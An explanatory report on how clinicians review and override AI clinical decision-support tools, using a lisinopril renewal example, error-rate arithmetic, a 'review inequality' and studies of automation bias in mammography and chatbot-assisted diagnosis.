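# How clinicians supervise and correct AI decision support, and how responsibility is handed over in stages

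## What the systems do and how clinicians can step in

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives clinicians warnings, scores, readings, advice or drafts about a particular patient, and in some cases acts on them. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades, such as a warning that appears when a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. Many newer systems run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can write a discharge plan or work through a diagnosis from a patient's notes. Clinicians therefore spend more time checking work that software has done. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a change in the clinician's role "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". It warns that this arrangement relies on people reviewing well and consistently, which they do not always do. This is partly because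 of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny. A system's supervisor is the clinician whose job is to check its outputs and step in when they are wrong.

### Five kinds of system

Alerts and risk scores are the oldest kind. The software monitors the medical record and produces a warning or a number. A typical system estimates how likely a patient on a ward is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a nurse or doctor once the estimate crosses a threshold. The output gives little information, so the clinician examines the patient and decides whether to start antibiotics.

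Image-reading systems mark or classify features in an image, such as a possible lung cancer on a chest radiograph or the cells in a bone marrow sample. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that identifies plasma cells, a type of white blood cell. A diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, normally requires abnormal plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the marrow, so a small miscount near that threshold can change the diagnosis.

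Advice chatbots answer questions in ordinary language. A doctor in an emergency department might ask which blood thinner suits a patient with failing kidneys and get back a few paragraphs with references. Drafting systems write what the clinician would otherwise have written, such as an order for a blood test or a reply to a patient's message. The draft has no effect until somebody signs or sends it.

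The last kind of system carries out the action itself. An automated insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose every few minutes without anyone approving each dose.

One difference between these is what happens if the clinician does nothing. An ignored sepsis alert changes nothing and an unsigned draft stays a draft, but the pump keeps dosing. There are many degrees of delegated authority between those extremes, and the same underlying model can be used at any of them.

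### What a clinician can do with an output

In a hypothetical case, a patient who has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for six years asks for another 90 days' supply. An AI system reads the request and the patient's record, including recent blood pressures, kidney tests, potassium level and other medicines, and recommends whether to renew the prescription. The record looks fine, so the system recommends renewing it. But the record is missing a prescription for spironolactone, which a cardiologist at another hospital added last month. Taken with lisinopril, spironolactone can raise potassium enough to disturb the heart's rhythm.

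| The clinician can | In the renewal case |
|---|---|
| Accept | Signs the renewal, and the pharmacy dispenses 90 days of tablets. |
| Edit | Agrees with the drug and the dose, but rewrites the note to the patient and adds a reminder to book a blood test. |
| Override | Has seen the cardiologist's letter, and refuses the renewal or halves the dose. |
| Ask for more information | Holds the request, phones the patient about new medicines and orders a potassium test. |
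| Take over | Puts the recommendation aside, reads the chart and decides the renewal unaided. |
| Have the system suspended | Notices that the system has missed outside prescriptions for several patients, and asks the practice to switch it off until someone fixes the gap. |

An override is any decision to reject or change what the system recommended. Halving the dose in a draft is an override, even if it takes a single keystroke, but rewording the note is not. A hospital that wants to know how often its staff disagree with a system has to count overrides separately from changes in wording.

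Asking for more information is easy to overlook, and in this case it matters most. A clinician who has not seen the cardiologist's letter has no reason to override the recommendation, because the record supports it. Only a phone call or a blood test would reveal the problem.

A clinician can take over for one case or for as long as the system is out of use. If the practice suspends the software, somebody has to do every renewal by hand, which is possible only if the practice still has enough staff who still know how.

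The system can also start the process by escalating a case to a clinician, either because the case falls outside set limits or because the system's answer is uncertain. A practice might set a limit such as "no renewal without a potassium test in the past year". Gitau gives an example of uncertainty in which a model rates a cell 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be something else. Many systems would report "plasma cell". Gitau argues that the model should give no answer when its confidence is below a chosen level, and should leave the cell to an expert. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, and Gitau notes that modern image models tend to be overconfident. Escalation would not have saved the lisinopril patient either, because nothing in the record gave reason for doubt.

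### Before, during or after

In prospective review, a clinician checks each decision before it takes effect and can correct any errors they find before the patient takes the medication. However, every request has to wait for a clinician, including the great majority that need no correction.

A clinician can interrupt an action only if it lasts long enough. A nurse can stop an insulin pump while it is running. After a prescription renewal is ordered electronically, a clinician has only a few hours to call the pharmacy and cancel it before the patient picks up the medication.

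Retrospective review happens after the decision has taken effect. The reviewer may find that the patient has been taking both drugs for a week, and can then stop one and order an urgent blood test, but cannot prevent the exposure that has already occurred. Retrospective review therefore suits decisions whose harm builds slowly or is easily reversed.

A clinic can review every past decision or only a sample. Reviewing a sample lets the clinic estimate how often the system errs, but helps few of the patients affected by the errors. Suppose 10 renewals in 1,000 are wrong and a reviewer reads 50 of the 1,000 at random. Each wrong renewal has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that the reviewer finds none of the ten is about 0.95 to the tenth power, or 60%.

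### Who does the checking

The clinician with the patient usually knows things that aren't in any database, but is usually in a hurry. In the renewal case, that clinician is the family doctor, who may remember the patient mentioning a cardiologist. A remote reviewer, such as a physician working through renewals for several clinics, may have more time per case but sees only the record, so would probably approve the lisinopril.

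A department can review many cases together and find patterns that no single case would reveal. For example, the lead doctor at the practice might look through three months of overrides and find that they cluster among patients who also see outside specialists, which points to the missing data. Above the department, a hospital committee decides whether to buy a system, which limits to set and when to suspend it. Its members seldom see individual patients' cases, and a doctor who distrusts one recommendation usually lacks the power to switch the software off.

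Physicians want a say in the higher-level decisions. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 85% of the 1,692 physicians surveyed wanted to be consulted about or responsible for the adoption of AI in their practice. But in a survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, 47% of physicians described their institution's process for making decisions about AI as "still evolving", and only 8% called it clear.

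### How often a system is right

A supervisor's workload depends on how often the system errs and in which direction. A flag means that the renewal system has marked a request as unsafe. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe requests that the system flags. Specificity is the share of safe requests that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are correct.

Suppose that 20 requests in every 1,000 are unsafe, and that sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

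| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 18 out of 116, about 16%, so roughly five flags in six are false alarms. In a kidney clinic where 200 requests in 1,000 are unsafe, the same software flags 180 of those and 80 safe ones, and the positive predictive value rises to 69%. Because the figure depends on the patients, a hospital has to calculate it for its own patients and cannot take it from a supplier's brochure. A clinician who opens only the flagged requests will never see the two unsafe requests in the bottom row.

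Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide when dangerous cases are rare. The system in the table is right 90% of the time, but a program that approved every request would be right 98% of the time and catch none of the dangerous ones. Gitau finds the same problem in bone marrow smears, where plasma cells may be only 1 to 15% of the cells. A model can score well on the abundant cells while missing the plasma cells that the diagnosis depends on.

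Sensitivity also trades off against specificity, since lowering the threshold for a flag catches more unsafe requests but raises more false alarms. Gitau notes that sensitivity comes first in screening, while a doctor confirming an existing suspicion may want a different balance. All these measures require a correct answer to compare with. Experienced blood specialists disagree about borderline cells, so a score of 94% on a test set means agreement with whichever experts labelled it.

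### Use and diagnostic accuracy in 2026

Use of these tools has grown quickly, at least in the United States. In the AMA's survey, 72% of physicians reported using AI in their practice in early 2026, up from 38% in 2023. (The association's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered.) The most common use was summarising research, at 39%, while 17% used AI to help with diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November more than half of physicians in a Doximity survey said they used AI daily. Usage logs, which don't rely on self-report, also show growth. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users of the advice chatbot OpenEvidence rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About half of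 their questions concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) adds that the share of questions outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35% in some specialties to 88% in emergency medicine. Clinicians are least equipped to notice a wrong answer in an unfamiliar field. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the data don't show whether the answers were right.

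In the main 2026 comparisons, AI diagnosed written cases more accurately than the physicians did. Microsoft built a system that chooses questions and tests step by step, and Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes its trial on more than 300 unusually hard cases. The system diagnosed 83% of them correctly. Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and internet search and 22% without, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Those physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals would send such cases to specialists. The trial was also a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

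Ordinary cases show a smaller gap in the same direction. Researchers in Boston gave an OpenAI model only the written records of 76 real emergency patients. At triage, when the least is known, the model's diagnosis was correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the model was a preview version of o1, which dates from 2024 and has long since been overtaken by newer models. In primary care, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Satalkin, 2026) compared a system called Doctorina with eight physicians on 150 synthetic consultations. Doctorina's first-choice diagnosis matched the reference answer in 82.0% of cases, compared with 57.0% for the physicians.

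It is less clear whether the lead extends to treatment. The physician Andrew Parsons, in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), argues that doctors are still better at deciding what to do once they know the diagnosis. In Satalkin's results, however, Doctorina scored 83.7 on treatment and the physicians scored 61.2, though the patients were synthetic, so the scores don't account for problems such as patients forgetting to take their tablets.

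Doctors disagree about the supervisor's role. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the emergency study, told Narang (2026) that deploying such a model does not by itself improve care, and described its role as a "second set of eyes". Others would give it a much larger role. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports on a *JAMA* opinion piece in which the former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and co-authors argue that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that physicians have to be in the loop. Utah has begun pilots of AI that renews prescriptions.

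## When a clinician's review makes decisions safer

John Whyte's statement to Owens that physicians have to be in the loop has some law behind it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The argument for such oversight seems so obvious that people seldom spell it out. It has five premises:

1. A clinician checks each output.
2. The clinician can tell when an output is wrong.
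3. The clinician has the time and the motive to look.
4. The clinician has the power to change the output.
5. The clinician's changes do more good than harm.

Review makes care safer if all five conditions hold. But any one of them can fail while the other four hold, as a few variations on the lisinopril renewal show.

A doctor's review can fail to stop the dangerous renewal in several ways. If the practice tells its doctor to open only the requests that the system has flagged, nobody reads this one, because it has no flag. Even if the doctor reads every request carefully, the cardiologist's letter may be at another hospital, and nothing on the screen looks wrong. The letter may be in the file but forty pages down, and the doctor has ninety renewals to clear before the clinic opens. Or the doctor may find the letter and refuse the renewal, but the order went out overnight and the patient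 has already collected the tablets.

The last premise is the easiest to forget. A doctor might stop the dangerous renewal and, in the same month, refuse thirty sound ones out of general unease. If some of those thirty patients then run out of blood-pressure tablets, the patients as a group may be worse off, even though the doctor checked everything, spotted the error and had the power to act.

A log with a signature on every renewal is evidence only that somebody checked. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

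### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person overseeing an AI system has to meet.

The person overseeing the system needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is called a pseudo-option, and so is a refusal that reaches the pharmacy too late. The person also needs epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. This knowledge needn't be perfect, but it has to cover the patient, the system and the likely effects of stepping in.

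Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and follow through. A severely sleep-deprived doctor may lack it, and so may a rested one whose job is too uneventful to hold a normal person's attention. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of staff who have to file a report each time they override the system. Some will let a bad output through to avoid justifying themselves.

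On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible and has the right intentions. If a doctor had no way of knowing about the spironolactone, then a hospital can't make the doctor morally responsible for the lisinopril error just by putting the doctor's name on the renewal. Legal responsibility may differ, and Sterz and colleagues caution against treating their account as a legal one.

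The conditions help explain why review fails at a particular hospital, but they are less useful for deciding whether it has succeeded, because they require "sufficient" power and knowledge and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much is sufficient. Other definitions are based on results. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), counts oversight as effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", and Gaube and colleagues assess it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. To apply such a definition, a hospital has to count what its reviewers get right and wrong.

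### Review as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to analyse how well reviewers catch wrong recommendations. Psychologists use the theory to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is a wrong recommendation. Each recommendation is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it, so there are four possible results.

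| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong | Error corrected | Error reaches the patient |
| AI is right | New error | Right decision stands |

The theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from right ones and how readily the reviewer overrides recommendations, a tendency called response bias. Of two equally able reviewers, the one who overrides more readily catches more errors but also overturns more good recommendations. An override rate, whether high or low, is therefore not evidence of good review.

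### The review inequality

Let p be the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, h the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right recommendations that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Without review, the share of decisions that are wrong is p. With review, two kinds of error remain: the AI's errors that the reviewer missed, p × (1 − h), and the errors that the reviewer introduced, (1 − p) × f. Review lowers the total only if

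p × h > (1 − p) × f.

In words, the reviewer has to remove more errors than they add.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recommendations, 50 (5%) are wrong and 950 are right, and the reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong ones.

| Right recommendations overturned (f) | AI errors corrected | AI errors left | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20 | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| 2.1% | 20 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
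| 1% | 20 | 30 | 9.5 | 39.5 |

A reviewer who wrongly overturns 4% of good recommendations raises the number of errors from 50 to 68, even though they correctly leave the other 96% alone. Good recommendations outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly overturning a small share of them can add more errors than the reviewer removes by catching a large share of the bad ones. If the reviewer wrongly overturns only 1% of good recommendations (f = 1%), errors fall to about 40.

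Dividing both sides by p × f turns the test into h/f > (1 − p)/p. As the AI improves, p shrinks and the right-hand side grows. The next table keeps h at 40% and varies the AI's accuracy. Its last column shows results for the earlier reviewer who did well, with f at 1%.

| AI errors per 1,000 | Highest f at which review breaks even | Errors after review when f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 128 |
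| 50 | 2.1% | about 40 |
| 20 | 0.8% | about 22 |
| 10 | 0.4% | about 16 |

The same reviewer, working to the same standard, prevents 72 errors when the AI is poor but adds about six when it is very good. Once the AI's error rate falls below about 2.4%, review adds more errors than it prevents. A hospital that upgrades to more accurate software may therefore make a useful reviewer harmful, and this could not be detected from the reviewer's work alone.

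Telling reviewers to override less helps only up to a point. The usual assumption in signal detection theory is that a reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve, centred higher for wrong recommendations than for right ones, and that the reviewer overrides when suspicion passes some threshold. Take the reviewer who overrides 40% of wrong recommendations (h) and 4% of right ones (f). On that assumption, raising the threshold until f is 1% lowers h to about 20%, and review then removes ten errors and adds nine and a half. Overriding less can therefore stop review from adding more errors than it removes, but this reviewer's best threshold still leaves about 48 errors, compared with 50 without review. To get down to 40, the reviewer has to become better at telling good recommendations from bad.

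So far every error has counted the same, which is seldom true in medicine. Let M be the harm done when a wrong recommendation reaches the patient, and W the harm done when a reviewer overturns a right one. The condition becomes

p × h × M > (1 − p) × f × W.

In the renewal case, M is large because high potassium can kill, while W may be a phone call and a few days' delay. The reviewer who raised total errors from 50 to 68 removed 20 errors of the first kind and added 38 of the second, so this review reduces harm if M is more than 1.9 times W. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, M would have to be about ten times W for the review to reduce harm.

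Overturning a correct recommendation can also do more harm than missing an error. Suppose an AI advises which patients with chest pain should go to hospital, and its typical error is to send someone who didn't need to go. If the reviewer misses that error, the patient spends an unnecessary night on a ward, but overturning a correct recommendation to admit could send home a patient who is having a heart attack. In this case, even the reviewer with f = 1% does net harm if W is more than about twice M.

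Reviewing also takes time. At two minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 33 hours, and the better reviewer in the first table prevents about ten errors in that time, or one every three hours.

The calculation rests on several assumptions. It treats each recommendation as either right or wrong, although many treatment decisions have more than one acceptable answer, and swapping one for another is not an error. It counts a correction only if the reviewer's replacement is right, so a reviewer who notices a wrong dose but substitutes another wrong dose has not corrected the error. It leaves out any later benefit from using the corrections to improve the system.

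It also assumes that h and f stay the same when p changes, which is doubtful. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If they do, h falls as the AI improves, and the test becomes even harder to pass.

The inequality compares reviewed AI with unreviewed AI, so it doesn't show whether a clinician does better with AI than without it. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* treats this latter comparison as the relevant one for clinical practice. It is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a new tool, but a health service deciding whether to drop prior review needs to know how the AI performs alone.

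### Clinician alone, AI alone, and both together

Most research compares clinicians with and without AI, and most of the results favour AI. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025 and found that 121 (about 86%) reported positive results. They warn against treating this percentage as an average effect, because the studies measured outcomes ranging from diagnostic accuracy to whether staff liked the software, often in controlled settings.

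Their more detailed results are more relevant to the review inequality. Sixty-seven studies of diagnosis compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 also reported how the AI did by itself. In the other 31, no one can tell whether the clinician raised or lowered the AI's accuracy. Only four of the 26 studies on treatment decisions defined success by what happened to patients.

Studies that compare a clinician alone, an AI alone and the two together usually find that the pair does better than the clinician, but seldom better than both. Researchers call beating both "complementarity". Liu and colleagues pooled 52 clinical studies in 2025. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that complementarity occurred less often than expected.

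In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons by reviewing 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Wrong advice from the AI usually made clinicians' decisions worse, an effect that researchers have studied in detail in experiments on automation bias. Experienced clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice in the two studies that tested this. But in five of the ten studies that tested whether expertise affected how clinicians used the advice, experts agreed with the AI less often overall, so they gained less when it was right and they were wrong. In terms of the inequality, expertise seems to raise both h and f, and whether that helps depends on how good the AI is. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only three used large language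 models.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave written cases to 70 US physicians and to a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians with ordinary reference sources scored 75% on average. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who saw it after giving their own answer scored 82%. The AI alone scored 87%. The difference between the AI and the assisted physicians was small enough to be chance, so the trial gives good evidence that the AI helped physicians but no evidence that their input improved on the AI's answers. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI.

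In a Google study, an AI system called g-AMIE gathered each patient's history and proposed a diagnosis and plan, which an overseeing primary care physician could edit. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports that the edits improved the diagnosis in 6.7% of scenarios and made it worse in 21.7%. When other clinicians did the first stage instead of the AI, the overseers' edits improved the diagnosis more often, in 20% of scenarios for physicians' work and 16.7% for that of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The inequality predicts this pattern, because a better draft has fewer errors to fix and more correct content that an edit could make worse. The pattern was weaker for treatment plans, where g-AMIE had more room for improvement.

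A large trial with real patients had the AI check the clinician instead. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of primary care doctors there, wrote their notes as usual. For half of the officers, GPT-4o checked the notes and showed a red alert when it detected a serious problem. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The uncertainty range was 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is consistent with a modest benefit or none.

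The officers' responses to the alerts may partly explain this. A panel of family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers could see the advice and had full authority to act on it, but they followed it fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000. Since no group of patients received care from the AI alone, the trial can't show whether following more of the alerts would have prevented treatment failures.

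### Do doctors lower a good system's accuracy?

In the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, having humans correct its errors is likely to make its decisions worse.

The essay's main evidence, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining humans and AI improved results where humans alone had outperformed the AI, but where the AI alone had done better, adding a human made results significantly worse than leaving the AI unsupervised. The essay suggests this happens because experts tend to distrust algorithms even when told that the algorithms are more accurate, and because their own skills may fade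 as they rely on AI. It also points to chess, where human players once improved a computer's play but no longer did by 2017. Two of the four authors have money at stake, since Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

The review inequality supports much of this. If AI error rates keep falling and reviewers don't change, review will eventually do more harm than good wherever the two kinds of error are about equally serious. But the essay's conclusion doesn't follow from AI being better on average. A doctor who would get 85% of cases right unaided can still improve the results of an AI that gets 95% right, if the doctor knows enough to correct some of the AI's mistakes and leaves its other answers alone. Whether the doctor's review helps depends on the doctor's h and f, which can't be worked out from the doctor's unaided score.

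Some evidence suggests that clinicians and AI do make different mistakes. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that groups combining several humans and several AIs gave the most reliable diagnoses, because each side could make up for the other's errors (Max Planck Society, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*). However, these were also written cases, and pooling many opinions is a different task from having one busy clinician sign off a draft. The difference in mistakes can also easily shrink if the AI sees the clinician's answer first. In a study by Everett and colleagues, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of sampled cases when the AI had already seen them, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

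The strongest reply to Emanuel and his co-authors is that the experiments leave out what a doctor learns from knowing or examining the patient, which gives the doctor the best chance of catching an error. In a written case, everything relevant is on the page, and the doctor and the AI read the same page. (Chess is a limited comparison for the same reason, because both players can see the whole board.) The family doctor who remembers a mention of a cardiologist can stop the lisinopril renewal even if the AI is far better at pharmacology. Tests built on written cases are therefore likely to underestimate h for a clinician who knows the patient.

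The physician Sumant Ranji argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that many of the studies in which AI outperforms doctors measure steps such as choosing tests or following guidelines, often with simulated patients, and that doing better on these measures doesn't guarantee better care. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which the AI improved the notes but had no clear effect on treatment failure. This is a good reason not to drop clinician review just because an AI scores well on tests. But the trial doesn't show that review works, because the clinicians were free to disregard the AI and often did.

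Emanuel and his co-authors could reply that the AI could get the missing facts if a practice connected its records to the other hospital's or let the AI ask the patient about new medicines. AI is already good at asking, at least in simulation. In a study the essay cites, physician judges rated Google's AMIE favourably for drawing out patients' complaints in 97% of consultations, compared with 50% for physicians, as Medical Economics reports. If the AI can obtain what the family doctor knows, the doctor's advantage shrinks.

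A clinician's review may still make decisions safer as AI gets better at using the record, because a growing share of the AI's remaining errors may come from facts the record lacks. Suppose an AI makes only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, eight of them because of missing facts, and the patient's own doctor knows the missing fact in half of those eight cases. If the doctor overrides the AI only because of such knowledge, h (the share of the AI's errors that the doctor corrects) is 40%, and f (the share of its correct decisions that the doctor wrongly overrides) might be as low as 0.2%. Review then removes four errors and adds about two. This satisfies the inequality, although that is harder to do when the AI is so accurate.

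A remote reviewer sees only the record and so has no such advantage over the AI. The discouraging results with written cases are therefore a reasonable guide to remote review.

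## Automation bias: accepting wrong advice

Automation bias occurs when a reviewer accepts an error because the software recommended it, despite having everything needed to catch it. The bias can persist even when the clinician has seen contrary evidence. Clinicians prone to it correct fewer of an AI's errors than their own knowledge would allow, which lowers h in the review inequality.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice. In the renewal case, a doctor who has read the cardiologist's letter about spironolactone might still sign for the lisinopril because the system recommended it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A doctor who normally asks patients about new medicines might skip the question when a request arrives without a flag.

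### From cockpits to clinics

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied how pilots in flight simulators used automated aids. Their definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The pilot reads the automated message instead of checking the instruments. According to *Black Box Warning*, a paper on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, Skitka's group argued that the mere presence of such cues makes people less likely to look for other information. *Check the box!* reports that crews in a simulator were as prone to the bias as people deciding alone.

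Goddard and colleagues had reviewed the medical studies of automation bias by 2012. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that in studies that recorded doctors' answers before and after computer advice, wrong advice overturned right answers at rates of 6% to 11%. It also cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, in which wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%.

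### Complacency, anchoring and reasonable deference

Automation complacency is a lapse in monitoring. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes it as most likely when a system has generally been reliable and the clinician is handling several tasks near the end of a shift. A complacent doctor stops reading renewals closely because the last three hundred were fine. Automation bias can also affect a doctor who reads every renewal closely but gives the system's recommendation more weight than the letter beside it. The two are hard to tell apart in omission errors, because a doctor who misses a problem the system didn't flag may have stopped looking, or may have looked and been reassured by the missing flag.

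Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one encounters, whatever its source. A diagnosis of "probable migraine" in a referral letter can anchor a neurologist just as a chatbot's answer can. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a computer's answer as part of automation bias, which leaves open whether a first opinion has a stronger effect when it comes from a computer.

Following a source that is usually right is often sensible, even though its advice will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI is right 95% of the time, the doctor alone is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 2,000 cases they disagree 370 times, and the AI is right in 285 of those disagreements (77%). A doctor with nothing else to go on should therefore defer to the AI, which means accepting wrong advice in the other 85. If the AI is right only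 70% of the time, they disagree 720 times and the AI is right in only 210 of them, so the doctor should not defer.

Accepting wrong advice is therefore automation bias only if the clinician had, or could easily have got, evidence that should have outweighed the advice. This complicates the experiments, because the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong, and the participants usually don't know how often that is.

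### How researchers measure it

The strictest way to measure automation bias is to record each clinician's answer before and after the advice. Goddard and colleagues proposed counting "negative consultations", in which a clinician starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and changes to a wrong answer. In a positive consultation, right advice corrects a wrong answer. Counting negative consultations excludes cases that the clinician would have got wrong without the advice. It doesn't exclude changes of mind that the advice didn't cause, so ideally some participants would answer twice with no advice.

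Other experiments compare answers given with wrong advice to answers given with no advice or with correct advice. The choice of comparison greatly affects the size of the measured effect. Suppose a group scores 70% unaided, 85% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Its score with wrong advice is 15 points lower than with no advice and 30 points lower than with correct advice, but half of that 30-point gap comes from the benefit of correct advice.

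### Wrong suggestions and missing prompts on mammograms

In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale that determines the patient's next steps. The researchers wrote a suggested category for each image and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

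| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Because the AI was fictitious, the result is about radiologists rather than any particular software, and newer models don't make it obsolete. The radiologists departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they weren't simply copying them. But, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, nobody read the same images without AI. The fall from 80% to 20% therefore combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the loss of help from right ones, and the two effects can't be separated. The radiologists also had some reason to trust a system that had just been right ten times in a row.

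A newer experiment used a real commercial product and did include unaided reading. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with AI prompts marking suspicious areas. The analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

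These were omission errors. Wrong prompts on healthy breasts did not cause similar harm, and the readers correctly cleared more of those cases with AI (39%) than without it (21%). For example, six of the ten readers wrongly marked one normal mammogram when working alone, but only two did when they saw the AI's three prompts, which had suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. The low scores seem to have reassured them, and the absence of any prompt may have done the same when the patient had cancer.

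On the missed cancers, the readers also made slightly fewer fixations per second, 0.44 compared with 0.47 unaided. This difference is small compared with the 32-point drop in sensitivity, which suggests that much of the drop came from how the readers judged what they saw. However, the fixation rate is an average over the whole image, so it can't show whether they looked at the tumour.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

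A chatbot gives a doctor a diagnosis argued in fluent prose, which may be harder to check than advice about a mammogram that the reader can see. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of such advice with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

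Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group with errors, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group with errors.

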